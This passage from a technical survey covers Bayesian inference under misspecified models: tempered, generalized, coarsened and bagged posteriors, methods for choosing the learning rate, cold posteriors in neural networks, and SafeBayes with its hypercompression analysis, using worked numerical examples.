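Another estimate of epistemic uncertainty uses the gradient, which measures how strongly a model's probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) combined this estimate with a noise estimate to predict whether answers are correct. The combination scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where several answers seem plausible, but close to chance (0.5) on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.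 Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of task.

A false answer that a language model gives every time is the closest parallel to an error shared by all members of an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, so they miss these errors. Misspecification could cause such errors, but so could training text that repeats a falsehood, because even a correctly specified model of that text would repeat it.

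*A Research Question*, an undated technical note, proposes a direct test of misspecification but reports no results. The proposal is to train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences made up of two symbols, and then test it on sequences in which each symbol has a probability of 1/2. In each training sequence, the first symbol's probability is either 1/3 or 2/3. As with the coin whose model allows only 1/4 and 3/4, an exact Bayesian learner would usually become nearly certain of one wrong value, although giving both equal weight would produce the correct forecast. Long balanced sequences are very rare in the training data, so the data do not determine whether a transformer will settle on one value or weight both equally.

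## Tempered, generalized and bagged posteriors

The posterior of a misspecified model concentrates as data accumulate, which leaves almost no epistemic uncertainty. Statisticians have tried to slow this concentration by giving the data less weight (tempered posteriors), measuring fit with something other than the likelihood (generalized posteriors), or averaging the posteriors from many resampled data sets (bagged posteriors). These methods often improve the width of credible intervals, but under most of them epistemic uncertainty still goes to zero.

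### Giving the data less weight

A tempered posterior, or power posterior, raises the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior:

p_η(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)^η

The power η is the learning rate. Standard Bayes uses η = 1, and η = 0 returns the prior. For the coin model, the tempered likelihood is θ^(ηh) (1 − θ)^(ηt), so with η = 0.1 a thousand flips have the weight of a hundred. In general, ηn replaces n in formulas for the posterior's width.

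Tempering can correct a credible interval of the wrong width. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's Gaussian example, the model fixes the variance at 1 but the data have a standard deviation of 3. A learning rate of 1/9 makes the 95% interval three times as wide and raises its coverage of the best-fitting mean from 49% to 95%. If the standard deviation is instead 1/2, the right learning rate is 4, because the model assumes more noise than there is. With several parameters, the correction is usually imperfect because the learning rate rescales the whole covariance matrix by a single factor, which generally cannot turn it into the sandwich covariance.

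### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

To learn the median of a population, a standard Bayesian must first model the population's whole distribution. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, avoid this by using a loss function ℓ whose expected value is lowest at the quantity of interest. For the median, the loss is the absolute error |θ − y|. The generalized posterior is

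p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × exp(−η Σ ℓ(θ, yᵢ))

If ℓ is the log loss, this is the tempered posterior.

They assume that a posterior should minimize the expected loss on the data plus a penalty for departing from the prior. They also require coherence, meaning that an analyst who updates on one observation and then another must reach the same posterior as one who uses both at once. They prove that the penalty must then be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the formula follows. The argument justifies the formula as a way of learning about the parameter with the lowest expected loss, but it doesn't show that this parameter gives good forecasts.

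A robust loss protects against outliers. If 99 measurements are close to 10 and someone mistypes the last one as 1,000, the mean is about 20 but the median is still about 10. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) uses another robust choice, the β-loss, for misspecified models. With β = 1 it is the log loss. With β = 2, the loss for an observation y is −p(y | θ) plus a term that doesn't depend on y. Under a Gaussian with variance 1, an outcome ten standard deviations from the mean has a log loss of 51 nats. With β = 2, its loss is only 0.4 higher than that of an outcome exactly at the mean.

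In the parabola example, however, the largest errors come from the ends of the curve, where the line fits worst, rather than from typing mistakes. Under absolute error the best line is still flat, but its height drops from 1/3 to about 0.26. Its error at x = 1 therefore grows from 0.67 to 0.74, and the generalized posterior still concentrates on that line.

### Choosing the learning rate

A general loss has no natural scale. Squared error in centimeters is 10,000 times squared error in meters, so the analyst has to decide how much weight to give the loss relative to the prior. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set this weight, such as making the expected loss from one observation equal to the expected loss from the prior. For the log loss, they regard the weight as fixed at 1 even when the model is wrong, but other statisticians adjust it there too.

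Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four methods. One was SafeBayes, which chooses η by how well the posterior predicts each new observation. The others work as follows:

- Holmes and Walker (2017) match information. They choose η so that a tempered update on one real observation is expected to change the prior as much as a standard update on one observation generated by the best-fitting model.
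- Lyddon and colleagues (2019) match the posterior to a bootstrap distribution, which gives η = tr(V J⁻¹ V) / tr(V). As before, V measures how sharply the fit worsens around θ*, and J is the covariance of the log likelihood's derivative. With one parameter, η is V/J.
- Syring and Martin (2019) match coverage. They resample the data many times and adjust η until 95% of the resulting credible sets contain the original estimate.

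Wu and Martin tested a linear regression in which the line was correct but the noise model was wrong. The true noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 at the lowest values of one input, 0.1 for the middle 90%, and 1 at the highest. In a second experiment, they used logistic regression to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better, although the true curve was not logistic. The table shows how often nominal 95% credible sets contained the true values in the most misspecified version of each experiment.

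| Method | Linear, n = 100 | Linear, n = 400 | Logistic, n = 100 | Logistic, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |

In the linear regression, Syring and Martin's method corrected the posterior's width. All the methods had the same squared error, because the learning rate had little effect on the posterior's center. In the logistic regression, the center was wrong, and none of the four methods could correct it. As the sample grew, the intervals shrank around the wrong threshold and missed the true one more often.

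Wu and Martin solved the second problem by using a different loss. They defined the threshold as the cutoff that misclassifies the fewest patients and built a generalized posterior from that loss. With Syring and Martin's learning rate, the posterior's intervals contained the true threshold about 96% of the time at every sample size. But this loss doesn't assign probabilities to a patient's answer, so the posterior has no noise estimate or mutual information to correct.

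Coverage of θ* is also the wrong test for model error. In the threshold example, J equals V, so Lyddon and colleagues' formula gives η = 1 and leaves the posterior unchanged, although every forecast is off by 1/2.

For the parabola, a newer formula gives a similar answer. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, starts from two normal distributions, one with the sandwich covariance and one with the covariance of the tempered posterior. The method chooses the η that brings the slopes of their log densities closest together:

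η = tr(VM) / tr(JM)

The matrix M sets the weight of each direction. If M is the identity matrix, η is never larger than Lyddon and colleagues' value, so the posterior is at least as wide as theirs. If M is V⁻¹, the formula becomes d / tr(JV⁻¹), where d is the number of parameters, and the resulting η also minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Unlike Syring and Martin's method, the formula requires no resampling and doesn't depend on a chosen coverage level.

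In the parabola model with one free variance, the ratio of J to V is 1 for the line's height, 1.51 for its slope and 0.65 for the noise variance. The second version of the formula gives η = 3/3.17, or 0.95, so the posterior hardly changes.

### Held-out data and predictive checks

Lee and colleagues argue that an analyst cannot give η a prior and estimate it from the same data as the other parameters. They set aside calibration data and use them to obtain a joint posterior over η and β, which earlier methods had not done. They offer two ways to score settings of η and β. Scoring the joint probability of the whole calibration set favors settings whose posterior gives high density to θ*. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual calibration points favors settings that forecast single outcomes well.

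Zafar and Nicholls proposed a simpler method in 2024, based on a posterior predictive check. The analyst simulates data from the fitted model and compares the log likelihood of the simulated data with that of the real data. A small p-value indicates a poor fit, and the analyst chooses the smallest η that the check does not reject. They applied the method to a complex model of how word meanings change.

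Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that the method cannot work for some linear models. If the noise variance is fixed and the prior on the coefficients is flat, the p-value is the same for every η. If the variance is free and has the usual reference prior, the p-value depends only on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients. The chosen learning rate is then the same whatever the data, and it is usually the smallest candidate. In Le's simulations, this choice produced 90% prediction intervals that contained 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1.

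For the parabola with its variance fixed at 0.01, the squared residuals are almost ten times as large as the model predicts, so the check rejects every learning rate η. It detects the missing error but cannot select a rate. With a free variance, the check gives exactly the same p-value for the parabola as for data from a true straight line, because the noise estimate already includes the error. Le notes that this result depends on the prior. Strong priors make the p-value depend on the data, but only because the prior and the data disagree.

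### Tempering the parabola model

The parabola model with one free variance has three parameters, so the average mutual information is about 3/(2ηn) nats. After 1,000 observations, it is 0.0015 nats with η = 1 and 0.015 nats with η = 0.1. With η = 0.1, it falls to 0.0015 nats after 10,000 observations. Tempering with any fixed η therefore only delays the disappearance of epistemic uncertainty.

An analyst could instead lower η until the reported uncertainty matches the error. With the noise variance held at 0.0989 and a flat prior on the line, the variance of the means is

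0.0989 (1 + 3x²) / (ηn)

At x = 1 the squared error of the predicted mean is 0.444. To match it, ηn must be about 0.89, so the whole data set must have less weight than a single observation. With 1,000 observations η is 0.00089, and with 100,000 it is 0.0000089. (If the variance is unknown and has the reference prior, Le's formulas show that the posterior is not even a proper distribution when ηn is 2 or less.)

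| Input | Squared error of the predicted mean | Variance of the means, η = 1, n = 1,000 | Variance of the means, ηn = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.111 | 0.0001 | 0.111 |
| x = ±0.58 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.222 |
| x = ±0.8 | 0.094 | 0.0003 | 0.324 |
| x = ±1 | 0.444 | 0.0004 | 0.444 |
| x = ±2 (outside the data) | 13.4 | 0.0013 | 1.44 |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 0.089 | 0.0002 | 0.222 |

The match at x = 0 is a coincidence. Elsewhere the added spread does not follow the error, because its shape depends only on the model and the inputs. At x = ±0.58, where the line is exactly right, the added spread is twice as large as at x = 0.

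Tempering also leaves the model's error in the noise estimate. At x = 1 the total reported variance is 0.099 + 0.444 = 0.543, compared with an actual average squared error of 0.454. Averaged over the inputs, the total reported variance is more than three times too large. The analyst also needed to know the error in advance to choose η.

### When the learning rate stops affecting forecasts

McLatchie and colleagues (*Biometrika*, 2025) proved that forecasts from posteriors tempered with different learning rates become indistinguishable as data accumulate. For every learning rate η in a fixed range that excludes zero and infinity, the posterior predictive approaches the plug-in forecast, which uses only the maximum-likelihood estimate. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two forecasts assign to the same event.

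The proof mainly assumes that parameter values near θ* give similar forecasts, and that both the tempered posterior and the maximum-likelihood estimate concentrate around θ*. It does not require the model to be correct. The result also covers generalized posteriors whose parameters index a statistical model, and learning rates that shrink with n no faster than about log(n)/n.

Their simplest example is a Gaussian with known variance 1 and a flat prior on its mean, fitted to data drawn from such a Gaussian. By their formula, the expected excess log loss after 10 observations is 0.048 nats with η = 1 and 0.12 with η = 0.1. After 1,000 observations, both are about 0.0005. They also fitted a Gaussian to data from a distribution with heavier tails, and a linear regression to data in which half the outcomes came from a separate outlier distribution. The learning rate again stopped mattering as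 the sample grew, but the forecasts did not approach the true distribution, because even the best-fitting parameter did not match it.

Choosing η by predictive accuracy is therefore ill-defined in large samples, and it is also unstable in small ones. When McLatchie and colleagues chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, they mostly got zero or infinity in small samples.

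The learning rate can still matter when data are scarce. If the prior is centered on the truth, a small η gives better forecasts because it keeps the posterior near the prior. A very large η can be disastrous. If three flips of a fair coin all land tails, which happens one time in eight, the plug-in forecast gives heads zero probability, while standard Bayes with a uniform prior gives it 20%. Even with 100 observations, some data sets in a similar coin experiment had a clearly best learning rate.

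Lee and colleagues point out that the theorem applies as the training data grow, whereas they hold the training set fixed and let the calibration data grow. They can therefore learn the best η for a given small training set precisely. But this helps only when the posterior has not yet concentrated.

McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering cannot correct poor calibration caused by a wrong model. They mention a proposal by Wu and Martin to raise each parameter value's forecast to the power η, in addition to tempering the posterior. Once the posterior has concentrated, this amounts to temperature scaling, which adds the missing error to the reported noise.

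### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Bayesian neural networks seemed to need the opposite correction. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that networks for classifying images and text predicted better with a learning rate above 1 than with standard Bayes. Researchers call such posteriors cold, because the temperature is 1/η. (Wenzel and colleagues raised the prior to the same power as the likelihood.)

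One explanation is that the networks' likelihood assumed too much label noise. Aitchison argued in 2021 that the curators of popular image collections keep an image only if several people agree on its label. Suppose three people label each image independently, and it is kept only if all three agree. The chance that they all choose a given label is the cube of the chance that one person does, so a recorded label carries as much evidence as three ordinary ones. A model that treats it as one person's answer should then use η = 3. In the Gaussian example with a standard deviation of 1/2, the model also overstated the noise, and the right learning rate was 4.

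Kapoor and colleagues added in 2022 that standard classifiers don't let analysts specify how noisy they believe the labels are, and that a cold posterior can. They also found that data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of each image, can weaken the likelihood and make the network underconfident. Izmailov and colleagues had found in 2021 that cold posteriors helped little without augmentation, so careful labelling may not be the main reason they help.

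A cold posterior concentrates faster, so its epistemic uncertainty is lower for the same data. McLatchie and colleagues relate their theorem to the cold posterior effect, but a theorem that the learning rate stops mattering does not explain why a high one should do better. Their assumptions also exclude Bayesian neural networks.

### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, stop the posterior from concentrating. They suppose that some ideal data follow the model exactly and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of them. Standard Bayes treats the ideal data as equal to the observed data. A coarsened posterior assumes only that their distributions are within some Kullback-Leibler divergence R of each other. Since the analyst rarely knows R, it gets an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The result is approximately a tempered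 posterior with

η = α / (α + n)

The effective sample size, ηn, is therefore always below α.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair, allowing for corruption that shifts the proportion of heads by about two percentage points. This tolerance gives α = 1,250. The prior puts probability one half on a fair coin and spreads the rest uniformly over all other values of the chance of heads. If 51% of 100,000 flips are heads, standard Bayes gives a fair coin a probability of less than one in a million, while the coarsened posterior gives it 96%. If 56% are heads, the coarsened probability is only 0.4%, so the method can still detect a shift well beyond the tolerance.

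They also fitted a mixture of bell curves to data from two skewed groups. As the sample grew, the standard posterior favored more and more components to fit the skewness, but the coarsened posterior continued to favor two.

The theorem about learning rates does not apply here, as McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge, because a coarsened posterior never concentrates. When α is large, its mutual information stops falling at about d/(2α) nats. For the parabola model with α = 1,250, that is 0.0012 nats, far too little to reveal the line's error. If the analyst instead sets the mean of R to the actual divergence of 1.15 nats, α is 0.87, close to the 0.89 needed to match the error at x = 1. The reported epistemic uncertainty then persists however much data the analyst collects. But the analyst's tolerance determines its size, it still does not follow the error across inputs, and the noise estimate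 still includes the error.

Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of coarsening is that the posterior may be too wide if the model is better than expected. The approximate formula also depends on how the analyst divides the data. With α = 1,250, updating on 2,000 flips at once gives them the weight of 769 flips, but updating on two batches of 1,000 gives them a combined weight of 1,111. The formula therefore lacks the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues require. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and Lai, 2026) adds that choosing the tolerance can take dozens of long computations, and that the method has no formal guarantee of correctness and failed in some simple experiments.

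### Bagged posteriors

Bagging uses the data to determine how much wider the posterior should be. An analyst draws many new data sets from the original one, with replacement, computes a standard posterior for each, and averages them. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved that if each new data set has n observations, the covariance of the bagged posterior is approximately

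(V⁻¹ + V⁻¹ J V⁻¹) / n

This is the standard posterior covariance plus the sandwich covariance, so the bagged posterior allows for how much the estimate varies between data sets.

Their motivation for the method is reproducibility. If two laboratories collect independent data and compute valid 95% intervals for the same quantity, the intervals must overlap at least about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). This test doesn't require a definition of the true parameter. In the Gaussian example with a standard deviation of 3, standard credible intervals overlap in only 64% of pairs, while bagged ones overlap in more than 99%.

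Huggins and Miller also fitted linear regressions to outcomes that depended on the cubes of the inputs. The bagged forecasts had a log loss between 0.2 and nearly 10 nats lower than the standard ones. When the linear model was correct, bagging was sometimes worse, by about 0.2 nats or less. With a fixed number of parameters, bagging's advantage must fade as data accumulate, since both posteriors concentrate on the same θ*. For the parabola model after 1,000 observations, bagging raises the average mutual information from 0.0015 to 0.0031 nats. It also raises the standard error at x = 1 from 0.02 to 0.03, but the actual error there is still 0.67.

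Bagging still has an effect in large samples when two parameter values fit equally well. In the earlier example of a fair coin, the model allows only the chances 1/4 and 3/4, and the standard posterior usually becomes almost certain of one of them. Across resampled data sets of n flips, the lead of heads over tails varies by about √n, so some favor 1/4 and others 3/4. In large samples, the probability that the bagged posterior gives to 3/4 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The mutual information averages 0.13 bits however many flips there are, and the average error of the forecast is 0.07 bits, compared with 0.21 for the standard posterior.

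Huggins and Miller first studied bagging to address this kind of instability in choosing among several wrong models, such as evolutionary trees. The instability requires a tie or near-tie between models. If the coin's true chance of heads is 51%, after 100,000 flips the bagged posterior also puts almost all its probability on 3/4, and its mutual information is close to zero.

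## SafeBayes: choosing the learning rate by prediction

Grünwald proposed SafeBayes in 2012 to temper the posterior of a wrong model when it fails to concentrate and instead spreads its probability over many parameter values that are all worse than the best-fitting one. Analysts usually temper a posterior for the opposite reason, that it concentrates too fast. SafeBayes tries several learning rates and keeps the one at which parameter values drawn from the posterior best predict each new observation. This can greatly improve a wrong model's predictions, but the remaining error still goes into the noise estimate.

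### A regression that gets worse with more data

Grünwald and van Ommen tested standard Bayes on a regression in which half the observations are trivially easy to predict. They tossed a fair coin for each observation. On heads, they set all the inputs and the outcome to exactly zero. On tails, they drew each input from a standard normal distribution and generated the outcome as

Y = 0.1 (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise, with noise variance 0.05

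The analyst does not know which inputs matter and averages over 51 linear models. The smallest uses no inputs, the next uses the first, and so on up to the first 50. The prior favors small models. All the models assume the noise has the same variance everywhere, which is false because the easy points have no noise. The class is otherwise adequate, since the model with four inputs contains the true regression function and the easy points lie exactly on that function. The best-fitting variance is 0.025, the average of 0 and 0.05.

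As data accumulated, the standard posterior moved to larger and larger models, and its predictions at first got worse. Up to about 100 observations, the expected squared error, averaged over all predictions so far, was about three times that of the best-fitting model. The posterior settled on the model with four inputs only after about 150 observations. With 100 candidate inputs instead of 50, recovery took much longer. In a control experiment without easy points, where the noise variance was constant, standard Bayes did very well with either 50 or 100 candidate inputs.

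A simpler version has a single input between −1 and 1, a true curve that is flat at zero, and polynomials up to degree 50 as models. After 100 observations, about 50 of them noiseless points at the origin, the standard posterior's average curve swung up and down to follow the noise in the others. SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and stayed close to the true curve. Standard Bayes also did well when given only the noisy points, so adding the noiseless ones made it worse.

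Grünwald and van Ommen call this behavior inconsistency, although their experiments only suggest that it would last forever with infinitely many candidate inputs. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification Under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford prove inconsistency for a more artificial classification problem, where the Bayesian classifier's error rate stays above the best achievable rate however much data it receives. The prior gives positive probability to the best-fitting distribution, but there are so many bad alternatives that one of them always happens to fit the data better, and which one keeps changing.

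The regression failure was milder when only a quarter of the points were easy or when the easy points had a little noise, and it was much shorter when the true coefficients were ten times larger. A prior that followed published guidelines largely prevented the failure when 50% of the points were easy, but with 75% the squared error was 20 times larger than before.

The failure also occurs without averaging over models. In a second experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen used a single model with all 50 inputs and a normal prior that pulls the coefficients toward zero, which is a form of ridge regression. Standard Bayes again predicted badly and recovered slowly. In this model, the mean of the tempered posterior with learning rate η equals the ridge estimate with penalty 1/η, so halving η doubles the penalty.

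### How a mixture beats its best member

During the bad phase, the posterior predictive had a lower log loss than the best-fitting member of the class. Grünwald calls this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. This can happen because the posterior predictive mixes many members and need not resemble any of them.

In this regression, each member's noise variance is the same at every point, but the mixture's variance changes from point to point. At the easy points, where all inputs are zero, members with different slopes make almost the same prediction, so the mixture's variance is only slightly larger than theirs. At other points their predictions differ more, so the mixture's variance is larger.

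Some illustrative figures show how this lowers the log loss. Suppose the posterior has settled on overfitted members that all have a noise variance of 0.00625, a quarter of the best-fitting value. Suppose also that they agree at the easy points, and that at the noisy points their predictions have a variance of 0.01875. The mixture's variance is then 0.00625 at the easy points and 0.025 at the others. Finally, let the average prediction at the noisy points have a squared error of 0.02. (Log loss can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.)

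| | Best-fitting member | Mixture | Member drawn from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss at easy points (nats) | −0.93 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Log loss at noisy points (nats) | 0.07 | 0.47 | 5.48 |
| Average log loss (nats) | −0.43 | −0.57 | 1.93 |
| Average squared error | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.044 |

The mixture's log loss improves more at the easy points than it worsens at the others, so the mixture beats the best-fitting member by 0.15 nats per observation, even though its squared error is 40% higher. A single member drawn from the posterior does far worse than either, because its predictions are just as confident at the noisy points as at the easy ones.

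In one run of the experiment, the mixture led the best-fitting member by more than 30 nats after about 90 observations. If the data had come from the model and its prior, the mixture would have led a member drawn from the prior by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). For K = 30 that is less than one in ten trillion, so such a lead is strong evidence that the model or the prior is wrong.

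This kind of failure is compatible with a theorem by Andrew Barron that had seemed to rule it out. The theorem guarantees that the mixture's total log loss will, on average, exceed the best-fitting member's by only a small amount, even if the model is wrong. In the regression, this amount is about 3 ln n nats plus a constant, or about 14 nats plus the constant after 100 observations. But the guarantee covers only the mixture's log loss. A log loss close to the minimum implies a squared error close to the minimum for a single linear model with Gaussian noise, but not for a mixture of such models.

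Hypercompression also distorts the division of uncertainty, but in the opposite direction from usual. In the illustration, the model reports a noise variance of 0.00625 everywhere, an eighth of the true value at the noisy points. At those points, disagreement among its members adds a variance of 0.01875, which the model reports as epistemic uncertainty. This disagreement partly substitutes for a varying noise level, which the members cannot represent.

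### The algorithm

SafeBayes looks for a learning rate at which the posterior does not depend on this kind of mixing. It has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. In the main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values from 1 down to 1/256, each about 21% smaller than the last.
2. For each learning rate and each observation i, compute the tempered posterior from the i − 1 observations before it.
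3. Calculate the average log loss on observation i of a parameter value drawn from that posterior, E[−ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)].
4. Add up these losses over all the observations, and choose the learning rate with the smallest total. If there is a tie, take the largest.
5. Compute the final posterior from all the data with the chosen learning rate.

A more conventional Bayesian approach scores each learning rate by the log loss of the mixture, −ln E[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]. This tends to choose a rate close to 1, where hypercompression gives the mixture a low log loss. In the ridge experiment, this approach is one way of setting the penalty by empirical Bayes, a standard method that performed best when the model was correct and failed badly when the model was wrong.

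SafeBayes takes the logarithm before the average instead of after it. By Jensen's inequality, which applies because −ln is a convex function,

E[−ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)] ≥ −ln E[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]

The mixability gap is the difference between the two sides. It is zero only if all parameter values with posterior weight give the observed outcome the same probability. Suppose a posterior is evenly split between a 1/4 and a 3/4 chance of heads. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2, so its log loss is 1 bit whether the coin lands heads or tails. A parameter value drawn from the posterior has a loss of either 2 bits or 0.42 bits, with an average of 1.21 bits. The mixability gap is therefore 0.21 bits. In the regression illustration, it is 2.5 nats.

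The SafeBayes score is thus the log loss of the mixture plus the mixability gap, a penalty for disagreement among the mixture's members. This penalty is nearly the same as the mutual information, which the model reports as epistemic uncertainty. If outcomes followed the mixture's own forecast, the expected gap would be the average Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(mixture ‖ member), while mutual information is the average of KL(member ‖ mixture). For the evenly split coin, the expected gap is 0.21 bits and the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

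Hypercompression cannot produce a good score on average, because no parameter value has a lower expected loss than the best-fitting one. The score can come close to that minimum only if most of the posterior probability is on parameter values that are nearly as good.

In the main regression experiment, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate near 0.4 after 100 observations. Its squared error fell from the start, and it soon identified the four relevant inputs. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same accuracy, as expected when half the observations carry little information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes. Several other model selection methods, including cross-validation and the Akaike information criterion, did not match it with fewer than 150 observations.

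### The randomized and in-model versions

The version described above is the randomized one, since it scores a parameter value drawn at random from the posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen also tested an in-model version, which scores the posterior's average parameter value:

−ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, E[θ])

This version forecasts with the average parameter value, and that forecast belongs to the model class, so it cannot benefit from a mixture either. In linear regression with a fixed noise variance, it chooses the learning rate with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. The randomized version adds a term for the posterior's spread, which is roughly proportional to the number of inputs divided by ηn. This term favors larger learning rates and matters most in small samples.

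Neither the in-model nor the randomized version of SafeBayes was better overall. Grünwald and van Ommen divided the actual squared error by the squared error expected under the model, so a ratio above 1 means overconfidence and a ratio below 1 means underconfidence. In the ridge experiment, the in-model version had the smaller squared error but was underconfident, while the randomized version's expected error was closer to its actual error. Standard Bayes was overconfident. With a fixed noise variance, the randomized version could predict worse than standard Bayes in small samples, because its extra term depends on whether the analyst set the variance sensibly.

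Leave-one-out cross-validation on squared error worked about as well as SafeBayes for prediction, but cross-validation on the mixture's log loss failed for the same reason as empirical Bayes. This failure may matter for newer methods, such as that of Lee and colleagues, which estimates η with held-out data. In their simulations of a state-space model (one with a hidden state that changes over time), the estimates of η moved toward zero as the model became more wrong. But a score based on the averaged forecast of each held-out point could still reward hypercompression.

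### Why a small learning rate restores concentration

Grünwald and van Ommen explain the benefit of tempering by rewriting the tempered posterior as the standard posterior of a different model. For each θ, define

q_θ(x, y) = p*(x, y) × [p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, θ*)]^η

where p* is the true distribution and θ* is the best-fitting parameter. If η is small enough, each q_θ has a total probability of at most 1, and one can assign any missing probability to an extra outcome that never happens. The functions q_θ then form an ordinary statistical model, which is correct because q_θ equals p* when θ = θ*.

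In Bayes' rule, p*(x, y) and p(y | x, θ*) are the same for every θ, so they cancel. This leaves the prior times p(y | x, θ)^η, which is the tempered posterior of the original model. Theorems about how the posterior concentrates when the model is correct therefore apply to it. A smaller η gives the data less weight, so the posterior concentrates more slowly.

The central condition requires that no q_θ have a total probability above 1. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for a Gaussian model with unknown mean, the learning rate must therefore be no larger than the model's variance divided by the true variance. If the model fixes the variance at 1 and the data have a standard deviation of 3, the limit is 1/9, which is also the rate that gives this model's credible intervals the right width.

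An analyst cannot make forecasts with the functions q_θ, because they contain the unknown true distribution. Only the posterior carries over from the correct model, so the forecasts still come from the original, wrong one.

### What the theorems cover

According to de Heide and colleagues, Grünwald and Mehta proved that a tempered posterior concentrates near the best-fitting distribution if η is below the limit set by the central condition. For a generalized linear model (a family that includes linear and logistic regression) with d parameters, the distance shrinks at a rate of about (d/n) ln n. The theorem assumes the analyst already has a suitable learning rate.

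Grünwald's 2012 theorem, which is about SafeBayes itself, requires the prior to give enough probability to distributions close to the best-fitting one. It also requires the ratio between the probabilities that any two parameter values assign to an outcome to stay below a fixed bound, a condition that linear regression with Gaussian noise violates. The theorem applies to the average of the posteriors after each of the n observations, instead of the final posterior people normally use. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, suspect that neither restriction is necessary, but they concede that relying on SafeBayes to find the right rate more generally "requires a leap of faith".

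De Heide and colleagues proved that generalized linear models satisfy the central condition for some learning rate, even if the noise is badly misspecified. Their proof assumes that extreme outcomes are exponentially rare and that the model contains the true mean of the outcome at every input. The second assumption excludes the parabola and threshold examples, where the model's mean is wrong. They suspect the central condition often holds in such cases too.

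### Tests on other models and real data

De Heide and colleagues also tested whether a prior that strongly favors small coefficients prevents the problem. They used the Bayesian lasso, which has such a prior, to fit waves of many frequencies to data with 50% easy points. The true curve was flat at zero, as the prior favored, but the standard posterior still fitted the noise, and its squared error initially grew with the sample size. The horseshoe, another prior designed for data with few relevant inputs, also failed, while SafeBayes predicted well. In a similar experiment with logistic regression, a fixed learning rate of 0.125 gave a much lower log loss than standard Bayes.

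The improvements were smaller on real data, where the models used the time and date to predict daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and nitrogen dioxide levels in London.

| Average squared error on test data | Horseshoe | Standard Bayesian lasso | SafeBayes lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle temperature (°C²) | 6.53 | 6.16 | 6.04 |
| London nitrogen dioxide (ppm²) | 1,169 | 1,201 | 1,142 |

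SafeBayes had 2% less error than the standard lasso in Seattle and 5% less in London, and it chose a learning rate below 1 both times. De Heide and colleagues say it "clearly outperforms" the other methods, but differences this small on two data sets are weak evidence that severe hypercompression is common in practice. Jansen had earlier tested a related method on several real data sets, and standard Bayes did somewhat better on most of them. Grünwald and van Ommen reply that Jansen's method was a hybrid that also did poorly in their own simulations, so it was not a fair test of SafeBayes.

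SafeBayes is also slow. With 25 learning rates and 1,000 observations, it has to compute 25,000 posteriors. Linear regression has formulas for them, but most other models require a separate round of sampling for each posterior. De Heide and colleagues report that their program for logistic regression could not handle data with many inputs.

The chosen learning rate also depends on the order of the observations, which is a drawback when the order has no meaning. The first few predictions can dominate the total loss because they rely on very little data. Ignoring the first half of the sample when scoring the learning rates helped considerably in two experiments with weak priors and made little difference in most others.

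SafeBayes has the greatest advantage over standard Bayes before the standard posterior has concentrated, since the theorem by McLatchie and colleagues applies after that point. In the regression experiments, the standard posterior eventually recovers when the number of inputs is finite. A lasting advantage would require a case like Grünwald and Langford's, in which the posterior never settles.

### What happens to the model's error

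When SafeBayes succeeds, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting member. In linear regression, the noise variance of that member equals its average squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen derive this from the expected log loss, which for a line with average squared error R and noise variance σ² is

R / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

For any fixed σ², the best line has the smallest R. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero then gives σ² = R. As in the parabola example, R includes any squared distance between the line and the true curve, so the model's noise variance includes it too.

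The regression with easy points does not test this, because its model class contains the true regression function. In that regression, SafeBayes raises the reported noise variance from an overfitted value to 0.025, the correct average, and removes almost all of the reported epistemic uncertainty. The noise estimate is still wrong at individual inputs, because it is 0.025 everywhere, while the true variance is 0 at the easy points and 0.05 at the noisy points.

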